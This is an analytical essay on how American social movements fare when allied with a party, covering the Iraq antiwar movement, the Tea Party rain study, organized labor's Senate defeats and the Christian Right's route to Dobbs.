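Environmentalists faced opposition from donors to both parties. Environmentalists' demands threatened oil, coal, timber and farm businesses, which had long-standing ties to Republicans but also gave to Democrats. By Karol's count, Republicans received 62 percent of contributions from oil and gas and 59 percent from coal in 1990. The rest went largely to Democrats, who had controlled the House for decades and whose support any regulated industry needed.

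Karol argues that Republicans' business ties made it harder for them than for Democrats to adopt environmental causes. Industrial donors had held Republicans back in the same way on civil rights in the 1940s. Democrats adopted environmental causes, and many donors who opposed those causes left the party. Energy and farm donors did not return to their earlier levels of support for Democrats even after the party won back Congress in 2006. By 2020, more than 80 percent of oil and gas contributions went to Republicans, according to Inside Climate News' *The Oil Market May Have Tanked, but Companies Are Still Giving Plenty*.

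Democrats could afford the loss. In 2023–24 they received about $41 million of the $149 million that the energy and natural resources sector gave to candidates and parties. If the whole sector had split its money as oil and gas did in 1990, they would have received about $57 million. The $16 million difference is small beside the roughly $524 million they received from finance, insurance and real estate. The estimate is rough because the sector includes much more than oil and gas.

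Donations from oil and gas companies may not have changed many votes in Congress. Over 28 years of records, the more often members voted against environmental policies, the more money they later received from these companies. The companies therefore seem mainly to have rewarded politicians who already agreed with them, though their donations could still affect policy by helping those politicians stay in office.

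A cause that threatened technology companies might meet more resistance from Democratic donors. The communications and electronics sector, which includes those companies, gave $331 million to candidates and parties in 2023–24, 79 percent of it to Democrats. But OpenSecrets includes employees' personal donations in that figure, and employees may not share their employers' views on regulation.

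## Organization: members, staff and protest after a party takes up a cause

A party can help a movement grow much faster than the movement could alone, because the party's supporters already follow politics and many of them will come to a rally or volunteer. But most of them are more attached to the party than to the movement. When the party wins an election, they may stop taking part because they trust it to deal with the problem.

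### What a party can lend and what it can draw away

A national march needs far more people than single-issue groups usually have as members, and organizers can look for them among a major party's supporters. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas studied how this worked in the movement against the Iraq war. Their book, *Party in the Street* (2015), is named after their term for people active in a party and a movement at the same time.

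Groups allied with the party can reach these people quickly. MoveOn, a liberal group with a very large email list, was one of the antiwar movement's leading organizations from 2003 to 2008. But the movement could use that list only as long as MoveOn wanted to campaign against the war.

Parties also train people in election campaigns to recruit volunteers, run phone banks and raise money, skills they can then use for a cause. Sympathetic legislators can help activists work inside Congress. In passages that Econlib (2015) reprints, Heaney and Rojas compare the antiwar movement with the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes, government spending and President Obama's health plan that began in 2009. Both led to new caucuses in Congress, organized days for supporters to lobby their representatives, and hired professional lobbyists.

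A party can also offer activists careers. A volunteer may become a campaign worker, then a congressional aide, then an official in the next administration. These careers attract ambitious people to the cause and give it allies in government, but they also give those people a reason not to attack the party. A new president fills about 4,000 jobs, and activists who take one can no longer organize protests against the administration.

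In the chapter *Beyond the Antiwar Movement and the Democratic Party*, Heaney and Rojas (2015) argue that the overlap between a party's members and a movement's members affects who has to compromise. If few people belong to both, party leaders gain little by addressing the movement's concerns, and movement leaders lose supporters by making deals. If many people belong to both, party leaders have to worry about primaries, but movement leaders also have to cooperate with the party to satisfy their own members. A large overlap therefore gives the movement more influence over the party but makes it harder for the movement to oppose the party.

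### Surveys of antiwar demonstrators

For their earlier article *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney and Rojas collected 5,398 surveys at 27 antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009. Most of the protests were in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Demonstrators answered questions about their party, the organizations they belonged to, past activism, reasons for coming and views on the war. The researchers also interviewed 40 movement leaders and attended lobby days, vigils and planning meetings.

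The largest protest the researchers covered took place on January 27, 2007, a few weeks after Democrats took control of Congress. They counted over 100,000 people, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by Econlib (2011). By October 2009, protests were drawing only hundreds.

The share of Democrats fell too, though mostly later. It ranged from 37 to 54 percent in 2007 and 2008, according to the political news site IVN. The University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), reports that it fell from 37 percent in January of Obama's first year in office to 19 percent that November, while the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent.

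Heaney and Rojas attribute the decline partly to activists feeling less threatened once Republicans lost power. They also argue that many Democrats had attended partly to oppose Republicans, a motive that weakened when their own party governed. Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend.

The third reason is that the groups that had connected Democrats to the movement stopped doing so. MoveOn kept its antiwar position after 2008 but put its effort into health care reform. United for Peace and Justice, the movement's broadest coalition, fell apart and in early 2010 announced it would become a network of its member organizations. Smaller, more radical coalitions took over. They were more hostile to Obama, which presumably made it even harder to bring Democrats back.

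### Did the party matter, or the war?

In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads*, Heaney and Rojas argue that people didn't stop protesting simply because the war was ending, since policy changed little when Obama replaced Bush. In November 2008 Bush had signed an agreement that required American troops to leave Iraq by the end of 2011. Obama had campaigned on getting them out within 16 months, but largely kept to Bush's schedule and even tried to negotiate for some troops to stay longer.

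Obama sent many more troops to Afghanistan than he had proposed as a candidate. The number there rose from about 35,000 when he took office to 100,000 in the summer of 2010. Roughly half that increase came after the protests had shrunk to hundreds of people, and it did not revive them.

Heaney and Rojas also compare Democrats with other activists. Democrats were more likely to cut back their participation, to think Obama was managing the wars well, and to turn to other issues. Everyone at the protests faced the same wars, so the wars alone should not have produced this difference. Activists with a strong attachment to social movements were more likely to keep protesting.

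The argument about policy is the weaker of the two, because a war can change greatly while policy stays the same. American deaths in Iraq fell from about 900 in 2007 to about 150 in 2009, and deaths in Afghanistan rose by only about 200. The protests also peaked in early 2007, just as Bush was sending more troops to Iraq. Readers of Econlib raised some of these points in 2011. One, offering what they described as a center-left Democrat's perspective, recalled objecting mainly to the decision to invade Iraq, the poor planning and the lack of an exit date. By 2009 the first two were in the past and Obama had set an exit date.

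This is also a problem for the comparison between Democratic and third-party activists. Many Democrats opposed the Iraq war but accepted the one in Afghanistan, as Obama did, while third-party activists were more likely to oppose both. Democrats could therefore have had more reason to be satisfied in 2009 even if they judged both presidents by the same standard. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know how the same people would have reacted if a Republican president had done what Obama did.

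Another reader pointed out that non-Democrats had left as well. Suppose a protest of 100,000 people, half of them Democrats, shrinks to 1,000 people, a fifth of them Democrats:

| | Early 2007 | Late 2009 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50,000 | 200 | 99.6% |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 800 | 98.4% |

If Democrats had left only as fast as everyone else, the later protest would have had 1,600 people instead of 1,000. Their faster departure therefore directly explains very little of the decline. The comparison exaggerates how many people in both groups abandoned the movement, because it compares one national march with ordinary rallies.

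Partisanship could still have had a large indirect effect. A national march needs permits, buses, publicity and a coalition to organize them. If that coalition depended on Democrats and on groups like MoveOn, its collapse would have reduced turnout among everyone else too. This is roughly what Heaney and Rojas mean when they write that Obama's election kept the movement from reaching "critical mass." This explanation is plausible, but the survey percentages alone can't establish it.

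In *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, the book's conclusion, Heaney and Rojas (2015) accept that burnout and a funding shortage after the 2008 financial crisis also hurt the movement. They claim that Democrats led the decline, and the surveys support this better than the stronger claim that partisanship caused most of it.

A later episode gives their argument some support. In September 2013 Obama was considering air strikes on Syria, a new conflict to which the earlier schedule for leaving Iraq was irrelevant. Rallies in the same four cities drew only a few hundred people each, and 19 percent of the 227 people surveyed were Democrats. This is only a partial test, because limited air strikes are much less alarming than an invasion and Obama called them off.

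The activist David Swanson, who reviewed the book for ZNetwork, agrees that loyalty to Democrats damaged the movement but puts more of the blame on organizations. Heaney and Rojas found that the main groups worked harder to bring people out in 2007 and 2008 while ordinary activists lost interest, and that leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010.

Swanson's main example against this is from March 2007, when House Democratic leaders wanted to pass a bill that kept funding the war, with restrictions Swanson considered toothless. Representative Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, wanted to fund only a withdrawal. MoveOn polled its members on the leaders' bill without mentioning Lee's plan, and Swanson writes that MoveOn's director, Eli Pariser, admitted the plan was left out because members would have preferred it. Swanson had campaigned for Lee's plan, but if this account is right,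 interest among activists may have fallen partly because organizations had stopped giving them anything ambitious to support.

If organizations were at fault, a cause can protect itself by keeping its own mailing list, staff and money. If members were at fault, the cause also has to recruit people who care more about it than about the party, and there are fewer of them.

### Rain on the Tea Party

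The Tea Party grew while Republicans were out of power. It held its first large national rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing income taxes. People in 542 counties took part, between 440,000 and 810,000 in total.

Republicans did well the next year in many places with large rallies, but conservative areas would produce both whether or not the rallies helped. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) solved this problem by using the weather. Organizers could not move the date, and people are less likely to stand outside in the rain. Among counties with the same usual chance of rain in April, luck largely determined which ones got rain that day, so any later difference between them should come from the rain's effect on the rallies.

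The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain with 2,170 that had less. They adjusted for the usual chance of rain, region, population, income, race, unemployment and past votes. Wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008. Rain cut the share of people who attended by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average of 0.16 percent.

Places with dry weather had a stronger movement and more Republican votes afterward:

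| Outcome | Difference in dry places |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organizers in 2010 | about 13% more |
| Attendance at the April 2010 rallies | roughly double |
| Donations to one Tea Party PAC in 2010 | about 14% more |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | about 6 points higher |
| Republican share of the 2010 House vote | about 1.6 points higher by county, 1.9 by district |

The organizers, most of them local leaders, are people with profiles on the websites of five Tea Party groups. The extra Republican votes seem to have come from higher turnout, because the number of Democratic votes hardly changed. In the week of the rallies, local newspapers published more about the Tea Party where it was dry, but the difference mostly disappeared afterward, except around a few important dates for the movement. The researchers think people who met at the rallies formed local groups,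 which kept persuading and organizing their neighbors.

The rallies also seem to have influenced Congress before the election. The American Conservative Union scores House members from 0 to 100 on selected votes. In 2010, members from dry districts scored three to four points higher, or about one more conservative vote out of 24. Democratic members from dry districts were about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the election. The retirement estimate is less reliable, because only about a dozen of the 256 House Democrats in the data retired.

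To estimate the effect of each protester, Madestam and colleagues divided the effect of dry weather on votes by its effect on attendance. Dry counties had Republican votes from an extra 1.04 percent of the population:

extra Republican votes per extra protester = 1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 13

Using rain to estimate how protest size affected votes is valid if rain affected votes only by reducing the number of protesters. But rain may also have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who came, or kept journalists away. The researchers acknowledge this, and their comparison of wet and dry places doesn't depend on that assumption.

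The researchers also estimate that the rallies brought Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes nationwide, which implies about seven votes per protester instead of 13. The upper figure still nearly equals the Republicans' national lead of about six million in the 2010 House vote. It is hard to believe that one day of rallies had that large an effect, and the researchers say that a cautious reading of their results gives a much smaller number.

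As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on hundreds of other April days from 1980 to 2008, when it could not have affected any Tea Party rally. For the Republican vote share, about 9 percent of these dates gave an effect at least as large as that of the actual rally day, in either direction. For all the outcomes combined, only about 3 percent did. The evidence that the rallies strengthened the movement and its allies overall is therefore better than the evidence for any particular number of votes.

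The study shows that a movement can turn one day's protest into a lasting organization while its party is in opposition. It measures the effect of larger rallies, but Republicans were out of power in every case it covers, so it can't show whether the same rallies would have achieved less under a Republican president.

### When party ties help most

After Republicans won the House in November 2010, participation in the Tea Party fell sharply. Heaney and Rojas saw a parallel with the antiwar movement, whose protests began to shrink after Democrats won Congress and nearly disappeared after they won the presidency. They also studied Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against banks and economic inequality:

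| | Antiwar movement | Tea Party | Occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest party | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats |
| Activists who identified with it | just over 50% at the peak | 58% | 30% |
| That party's position as the movement grew | Out of power | Out of power | Held the presidency and the Senate |
| When participation fell | After wins in 2006 and 2008 | After winning the House in 2010 | No clear link to elections |

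The first two cases suggest that party ties help a movement most when the party is out of power. The party's supporters then have an opponent to protest against, and its politicians can promise more because they don't yet have the power to deliver it. Swanson recalls that in 2005 and early 2006, many Democrats in Congress committed to ending the Iraq war. In 2007, with Democrats in the majority, 81 House members signed a letter refusing to fund more war, but almost all of them then voted to fund it.

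The parallel is imperfect because Tea Party rallies had shrunk well before Republicans won the House. The average share of people attending fell from 0.16 percent in April 2009 to 0.07 percent a year later. By then local groups had turned from rallies to regular meetings, fundraising and elections. Protest attendance is therefore a poor measure of a movement's strength, especially when the movement has moved into a party.

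The Tea Party had also prepared better than the antiwar movement for its party's victory. Its organizations endorsed at least 201 candidates in the 2010 Republican primaries, about three-quarters of whom were not incumbents. The antiwar movement supported a few challengers, such as Ned Lamont, who ran for the Senate in Connecticut in 2006, but it never tried to replace Democrats on that scale. After 2010 the Tea Party had many allies in office who were indebted to it for its support.

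A review published by Good Authority, a political science site, concludes that close ties to a party can be an advantage, since the Tea Party was the closest of the three movements to a party and the most successful. But the Tea Party also had rich donors who wanted lower taxes, while the antiwar movement "ran on a shoestring budget." The Tea Party's demands also fitted what most Republicans already believed. With only three movements to compare, the effects of these advantages can't be separated from the effect of the party tie.

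Occupy doesn't fit the pattern, since it grew while Democrats held the White House and its activity didn't follow elections. It had weak ties to the party, though, and avoided lobbying and campaigns, so it is better evidence about movements without a party. Such movements can grow under a friendly president, but independence does not make them last. Police cleared Occupy's main camps within months, and the movement left little organization to replace them.

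The Vietnam-era antiwar movement is a harder exception to explain, since it grew enormously under a Democratic president. The draft gave young men a personal reason to protest no matter which party governed. Heaney and Rojas add that opinion was much less divided by party on Vietnam than on Iraq. The pattern probably holds best when the parties are highly polarized and a movement's supporters have little personally at stake.

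Labor unions, another exception, grew quickly in the late 1930s while their Democratic allies governed. They relied on members who paid dues and had contracts to defend no matter which party was in power, rather than on volunteers who might lose interest after an election.

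## Two long alliances: organized labor and the Christian Right

Organized labor has worked with the Democrats since the 1930s, and the Christian Right with the Republicans since about 1980. Labor won its most important law at the start of its alliance and has since repeatedly failed to get Congress to strengthen it. The Christian Right got little from Congress, but about 42 years into its alliance, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

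### What labor won and then lost

Before 1935, most American employers could fire people for joining a union. The National Labor Relations Act of that year, often called the Wagner Act, banned this. It also required employers to bargain with any union chosen by a majority of their workers and created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to enforce these rules. Union membership rose from under 4 million in 1935 to more than 14 million in 1945. In 1938 Congress added a national minimum wage and overtime pay.

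Labor's alliance with the Democrats was probably as much a result of the Wagner Act as a cause of it. Unions ran their first large national campaign for Franklin Roosevelt in 1936, a year after the act passed, and Roosevelt had endorsed the bill only after the Senate approved it.

Congress cut back labor's rights in 1947, after a wave of strikes. Section 14(b) of the Taft-Hartley Act let states ban contracts that require all workers represented by a union to help pay for it. Under these bans, known as right-to-work laws, workers can benefit from a union contract without paying the union. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, vetoed the act, but the House voted 331 to 83 to override him. Time's *The Majority Rules* reported that 106 Democrats voted to override and 71 voted to support Truman.

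The Democrats' 1948 platform called for repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman won, and the party took back both chambers of Congress. In the House, Speaker Sam Rayburn offered a compromise that kept the president's power to seek court orders against major strikes. Most labor leaders quietly accepted it, according to Time, but John L. Lewis of the mineworkers refused, and some Democrats from coal districts voted no. The compromise lost 211 to 183. In the Senate, an amendment to remove the provision for court orders failed 44 to 46. Green (1949), writing in the socialist press, reported that senators then accepted 28 amendments from Robert Taft, who had co-written the act.

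In 1949, opponents had enough votes to block repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act without a filibuster. Labor had the support of the Democratic platform and President Truman, but most southern Democrats in Congress sided with Republicans.

### Five more attempts

Later bills came closer, and several had majority support in the Senate:

| Bill | Senate seats held by Democrats and allies | Best vote to end debate | Votes needed |
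|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of section 14(b), 1965–66 | 68 | 51–48 | 66 |
| Labor law reform, 1978 | 61 | 58–41 | 60 |
| Ban on permanently replacing strikers, 1994 | 56 | 53–46 | 60 |
| Employee Free Choice Act, 2009–10 | 60 at most | No vote | 60 |
| PRO Act, 2021–22 | 50 | No vote | 60 |

The figures for the first three bills come from *How the Filibuster Has Hurt American Workers and Protected Corporate Influence* (DiVito 2021). Until 1975, the Senate needed two-thirds of senators voting to end debate.

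President Lyndon Johnson promised to fight for repeal of section 14(b) in return for labor's support in 1964, according to Time's *Squaring Off Over 14(b)*. The House passed the repeal bill in July 1965 by 221 to 203. Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, then organized a filibuster.

In *A Crowded Agenda*, Johnston (2015) puts much of the blame on Johnson and the Democratic leaders in Congress. They placed repeal at the end of a long list that included Medicare and voting rights, although the bill needed only a paragraph of text. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, accepted the delay and assured Johnson that he was "an American before he was a labor leader." Many other union leaders saw it as a betrayal.

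Johnston thinks the delay eliminated any chance of passage. But supporters seem unlikely to have found another 15 senators anyway, and a union lobbyist had warned in August 1965 that they could not reach two-thirds. Still, Johnson had worked hard to win Dirksen's support for the Civil Rights Act the year before, and he never made a comparable effort for labor.

By the 1970s the Wagner Act had become easy to evade. A company that illegally fired a union organizer usually only had to rehire the person with back pay, often after a year at the NLRB and another in court. Shelton's *"Compulsory Unionism" and Its Critics* (2017) describes how unions gave up on repealing section 14(b) and asked for better enforcement instead. Their bill would have doubled the back pay, sped up union elections and barred offending companies from federal contracts for three years.

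The House passed the labor law reform bill in 1977. The Senate took up President Jimmy Carter's Panama Canal treaty first, which gave business groups several extra months to organize. Together the two sides sent five million pieces of mail, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Battle Over Labor Law Reform*. Supporters weakened the bill and tried six times to end a Republican-led filibuster. Their closest attempt fell two votes short, with support from 14 Republicans but not from 15 Democrats.

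Shelton argues that business lobbying would have failed if groups such as the National Right to Work Committee hadn't spent years persuading people that unions were coercive. Their campaign may have helped with undecided senators, but most of the opposition came from southern and western states with right-to-work laws, where politicians had been voting against labor since 1947.

In 1994, with Bill Clinton in the White House, a bill to stop companies from permanently replacing strikers also passed the House and failed in the Senate. Clinton tried to achieve part of it by executive order, but a federal court struck the order down.

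The Employee Free Choice Act would have required employers to recognize a union as soon as a majority of workers signed cards, without a secret ballot. In 2007 no Senate Democrat voted against it, according to The Washington Times (2007), but President George W. Bush would have vetoed it. Two years later Barack Obama was president and ready to sign it. Arlen Specter, the only Republican who had voted for it in 2007, announced his opposition, the Los Angeles Times reported, and joined the Democrats soon afterward. The law firm Proskauer noted that three other Democratic senators, Dianne Feinstein, Thomas Carper and Blanche Lincoln, then expressed reservations.

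Democrats dropped the card provision in July 2009, and leaders turned to health care. The party lost its sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010. As The Stranger points out, neither chamber voted on the bill in 2009 or 2010. Some of the support in 2007 had evidently been shallow, because senators could please the unions without any risk that the bill would become law.

The PRO Act of 2021 would have let unions collect fees in right-to-work states. It passed the House by 225 to 206 but never reached a vote in the Senate, where it had no prospect of 60 votes. Three of the 50 Senate Democrats, Mark Kelly, Kyrsten Sinema and Mark Warner, did not co-sponsor it. The House also put fines for employers who break labor law into its budget bill that year, to get around the filibuster. That bill stalled in the Senate, and the smaller version that became law in 2022 left the fines out.

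Kelly, Sinema and Warner all represented right-to-work states, as did Lincoln and several of the Democrats who hesitated in 1978. The senators whose votes unions still needed mostly came from states with few union members and strong business opposition, while unions had the most members to mobilize in states whose senators already supported them.

### How many votes unions bring

Unions' weakness in Congress is surprising given how much they help Democrats win. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) estimates how much they help by studying what happened after states passed right-to-work laws between 1980 and 2016.

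States that pass these laws differ from those that don't, so comparing whole states would be misleading. The researchers instead compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where people are much more alike. They used about 200 counties in nearly 400 pairs. Seven states adopted a law during the period: Idaho, Texas, Oklahoma, Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin and West Virginia. The calculation for one pair looks like this, with invented numbers:

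| | Democratic share before the law | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County in the state that passes the law | 50.0% | 44.0% | −6.0 |
| Neighbor across the border | 49.0% | 46.5% | −2.5 |
| Difference | | | −3.5 |

Democrats lost ground in both counties, but they lost 3.5 points more where the law changed. The study's actual estimate for presidential elections was also 3.5 points. Turnout fell by about 2 points as well. The estimates for governor and Senate races were similar but less certain.

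Because the vote shares count only the two main parties, a loss of 3.5 points lowers the Democrats' lead by seven. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Michigan and Wisconsin, which had recently passed right-to-work laws, by less than one point each. If the estimate applies to those states as a whole, Clinton would have won them without the laws, but Donald Trump would still have won the Electoral College.

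Surveys suggest how this happened. After a state passed a right-to-work law, workers outside professional and managerial jobs were 11 percentage points less likely to say anyone had urged them to register or vote. Professionals and managers reported no clear change. Unions' share of state and local campaign money also fell. In Michigan, eight large unions together lost nearly 10 percent of their revenue, and seven of them cut political spending as they worked to keep members who could now stop paying.

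The estimate is surprisingly large, since most experiments find that campaign contact hardly changes whom people vote for. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that unions are more persuasive because they have lasting ties to workers. Or the laws may have coincided with other changes that hurt Democrats. Four of the seven states passed theirs after 2010, when Republicans were winning state governments and passing many conservative policies. The result held up when the researchers accounted for voter identification laws and some other conservative bills, and when they left out 2016. Trends on the two sides of the border had also been parallel before the laws passed. So Democrats probably did lose votes because of the laws, but seven states are too few to be confident about how many.

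The study measures only what Democrats lose when unions weaken, so unions' full contribution may be larger. In return, Democrats have mostly given labor things that don't need 60 senators, such as sympathetic appointees to the NLRB and the 2021 rescue of union pension plans. Unions also lobbied for Medicare and many other programs that benefited far more people than their own members. State policy moved well to the right after right-to-work laws passed, which suggests that strong unions had been influencing it. But some of that shift must come from the Republican victories that produced the laws.

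In Michigan, a bare majority was enough for Democrats to deliver what labor wanted. They took full control of the state government in 2023 for the first time in about 40 years, with a two-seat majority in each chamber, and repealed the right-to-work law within three months. In Washington, 68 Democratic senators had not been enough to repeal section 14(b).

### Abortion, from the 1980 platform to *Dobbs*

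The Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The political scientist William Galston, writing in Public Seminar, describes how the movement against the ruling joined Ronald Reagan's coalition, along with evangelical Protestants. Many evangelicals had voted for Jimmy Carter in 1976 but turned against him, partly because his administration was prepared to deny tax exemptions to private Christian schools set up to avoid desegregation.

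The 1980 Republican platform endorsed a constitutional amendment to protect unborn children and called for judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life." The amendment never passed, and its best result in the Senate was 49 to 50 in 1983, when it needed 67 votes.

Judicial appointments at first seemed to be another disappointment for anti-abortion groups. They opposed Reagan's first Supreme Court appointee, Sandra Day O'Connor, in 1981. By 1992 Republican presidents had chosen eight of the nine justices, but that year the Court upheld the core of *Roe* by five votes to four. O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, all appointed after the 1980 platform, wrote the main opinion.

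The movement's allies then learned to insist on nominees who had already proved their loyalty, like the groups in Bawn and colleagues' invented country. In 2005 George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, a White House lawyer who had never been a judge, to the Supreme Court. Conservatives objected that they could not tell how she would rule, and she withdrew within a month. Bush chose Samuel Alito instead.

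In 2016 a Republican Senate refused to consider Obama's nominee for an empty seat on the Court. Trump, who had once supported abortion rights, published a list of possible justices to reassure conservatives. After Trump won, Senate Republicans ended the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees and confirmed three new justices, none with more than 54 votes. In June 2022 those three joined Clarence Thomas and Alito, who wrote the opinion, to overrule *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

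Better screening made a large difference. Of the first five justices whom Republican presidents added after the 1980 platform, only two voted to overrule *Roe* when they had the chance, compared with four of the next five.

The Christian Right was strong inside the Republican Party long before this. *Godless Democrats and Pious Republicans?* (2015) cites a 1994 report that the movement dominated 18 state Republican parties and had considerable control in 13 others. Schlozman told Engler and Engler that the movement had turned the fight against *Roe* into a project of the whole party, whereas an ordinary pressure group would have lobbied legislators one at a time.

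Most of the Christian Right's other national demands failed. A constitutional amendment to allow organized prayer in public schools won 56 Senate votes in 1984, 11 short of what it needed. Amendments against same-sex marriage failed in 2004 and 2006, and the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Schlozman adds that the movement had to give up the idea of a Christian America and come second to economic conservatives for a long time. Even on abortion, the Republican Party's 2024 platform left the question to the states and dropped the party's long-standing call for a national ban.

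### Why courts suited this cause

*Roe* interpreted the Constitution, so Congress could not overturn it with an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers and then 38 states. The Supreme Court could overrule *Roe* with five votes, and a president could appoint each of those justices with the support of about half the Senate.

Supreme Court appointments also accumulate. Thomas, confirmed in 1991, was still on the Court 31 years later, so the Christian Right could lose several presidential elections without losing everything it had gained. By contrast, when a labor bill fell two votes short in 1978, its supporters had to start again in the next Congress. Labor's appointees to the NLRB serve for only five years, and each new president's majority tends to reverse the previous one's decisions.

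Most voters opposed banning abortion, so a vote for a judge was also safer for a senator than a vote for a ban. Senators could say they were judging a nominee's qualifications. Few voters follow the details of judicial appointments, so the party was freer to satisfy its activists.

Courts are much better at removing a law or ruling than at writing a new one. Anti-abortion groups needed the Supreme Court to stop protecting abortion so that state legislatures could ban it. Thirteen states already had bans written to take effect if *Roe* were overturned. Unions needed new penalties for employers, which only Congress could create.

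Labor's opponents did use the courts. Shelton recounts that the National Right to Work Committee set up a legal arm in 1968, modeling its strategy on civil rights groups' lawsuits against segregation. It paid for a case against union fees that about 600 of Detroit's 12,000 teachers joined. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that public employees could refuse to fund a union's politics but could still be required to pay for bargaining. It overruled that decision in 2018 in *Janus v. AFSCME*, and public employees nationwide no longer had to pay anything. All five justices in the majority were Republican appointees, and three of them later voted to overrule *Roe*.

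### Did either movement have somewhere else to go?

The political scientist Paul Frymer developed the theory of electoral capture to explain why American parties had done so little for Black voters. According to a review of his 1999 book *Uneasy Alliances*, a group is captive when it is so small and votes so uniformly that one party can take it for granted and the other can ignore it. About nine in ten Black voters have supported Democrats for decades, according to The Bulwark's *Are Black Voters Really Leaving the Democratic Party?*. Frymer argues that Democratic leaders have therefore paid more attention to white swing voters. His main recent example was Bill Clinton, who kept his distance from Black Americans to attract conservative votes.

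A captured group is at a disadvantage because a loyal voter who stays home lowers a party's lead by one vote, while a swing voter who moves to the other party lowers it by two, one lost and one gained by the rival. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of voters, and 90 percent of them support party A. If a fifth of those supporters stay home in protest, A's lead falls by about 1.8 points. But if giving the group what it wants would drive 1 percent of all voters from A to the other party, A's lead would fall by 2 points, so A's leaders would rather face the protest.

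The history of Black voters supports the theory in one respect, since their largest legal gains came before Democrats could count on them as fully as they later did. Milkis, Tichenor and Blessing (2013), in *Rallying Force*, explain that Johnson saw a larger Black vote as the Democrats' best replacement for the white southerners they were losing, and that many Black voters distrusted a president from the South. Johnson therefore had to earn their support. Electoral competition was only part of the reason for these gains, since this was also a time of mass protest.

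In late 1965, after repeal of section 14(b) first failed, unions publicly threatened to withhold support from Democrats in the next year's elections. The Senate held two more votes in February 1966, and both failed. Johnston compares the unions' position to the one Frymer describes, because Republicans were so hostile to labor's main demands that unions had little choice but to stay.

Individual unions sometimes backed Republicans. In 1980 the air traffic controllers' union endorsed Reagan. Its members went on an illegal strike the following summer, and Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. This probably encouraged few other unions to back Republicans too.

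Unions have also tried to punish Democrats without helping Republicans. In 2010 they spent about $10 million on a primary challenge to Senator Blanche Lincoln, one of the Democrats who had hesitated over the Employee Free Choice Act. Lincoln narrowly won the primary and then lost the seat to a Republican who was worse for labor.

Capture explains why Democratic leaders put labor's bills behind Medicare in 1965 and health care in 2009, but it explains the final defeats less well. In 1978 the leaders called six votes and weakened the bill to win over the last few senators, which a party would be unlikely to do for a group it was ignoring. Most of the party supported labor, but labor still lost because Senate rules required more votes than that support provided.

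The Christian Right's threat to leave the Republican Party was most credible at the beginning, when evangelicals who had voted for Carter could plausibly have gone back to the Democrats. By the 1990s this was much harder to imagine, and Frymer compared the movement's position with that of Black voters. The comparison was reasonable at the time, because after three straight Republican presidential terms the Court had just reaffirmed *Roe* and the amendment was no closer to adoption.

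The movement and its allies later gained influence mainly by working within the party, in primaries, state parties and judicial nominations, rather than by threatening to leave. In 2005 they stopped a Republican president's Supreme Court nominee. The threat to stay home did matter in 2016, when many religious conservatives doubted Trump and the next president would fill an empty seat on the Court. Trump issued his list of judges to answer those doubts. A group with no other party to turn to can therefore still have influence if it helps choose its party's candidates and appointees. Labor had this kind of influence in Michigan, but not in Arkansas.

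### Do American institutions favor conservative movements?

*Why U.S. Conservative Movements Are Winning* (*Mobilization*, 2022) attributes this difference mainly to institutions. Conservative movements have won a series of policies that most people don't want, despite worse coverage in the mainstream press. The article attributes this partly to the Republican Party, which has moved further right and has less conflict among its allied groups than the Democrats do. The Electoral College and the Senate also let Republicans govern without winning a majority of voters, and obstacles to national legislation hurt progressives more because they need new laws. Conservative media add to the advantage.

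The same judges could satisfy two allied groups: business, which wanted weaker unions (*Janus*), and the Christian Right, which wanted to end *Roe* (*Dobbs*). Labor's bills, by contrast, competed with those of its partners for time in the Senate. Minority rule also mattered, since Trump lost the popular vote in 2016 but appointed three of the five justices who overruled *Roe*.

DiVito looked for bills since 1947 on workers' rights and corporate conduct that won at least 50 votes in the Senate, but not enough to end debate, and that seemed to have the support of the House and the president. She found nine. Eight would have helped workers or restrained companies, and the other became law in a similar form two years later. Democrats held the House and the presidency together for 20 of those years and Republicans for 10, so liberal bills had more chances to fail this way. That difference alone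 would not produce a ratio of eight to one, but nine bills are too few to settle the matter.

The institutional argument explains differences between routes to policy better than differences between ideologies. Like labor, the Christian Right failed when it needed two-thirds of the Senate, even though its school prayer amendment won a larger share of senators than repeal of section 14(b) had. Meanwhile, supporters of same-sex marriage won nationwide before a Supreme Court with five Republican appointees. A movement on either side does better if it can get what it wants from judges, or by keeping Congress from acting, than if it needs a controversial new law.

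### How long the gains took

The table counts from the year when the party, or its members in office, clearly committed to each demand:

| Demand | Party commitment | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to organize | None before unions' 1936 campaign | Won in 1935 | 0 |
| Repeal of Taft-Hartley or section 14(b) | 1948 | Not won by 2026 | 78 so far |
| Medicare, with labor's support | 1960 | Won in 1965 | 5 |
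| Repeal of Michigan's right-to-work law | 2012 | Won in 2023 | 11 |
| Federal ban on one method of abortion | 1995 | Won in 2003 | 8 |
| Judges who would overrule *Roe* | 1980 | Won in 2022 | 42 |
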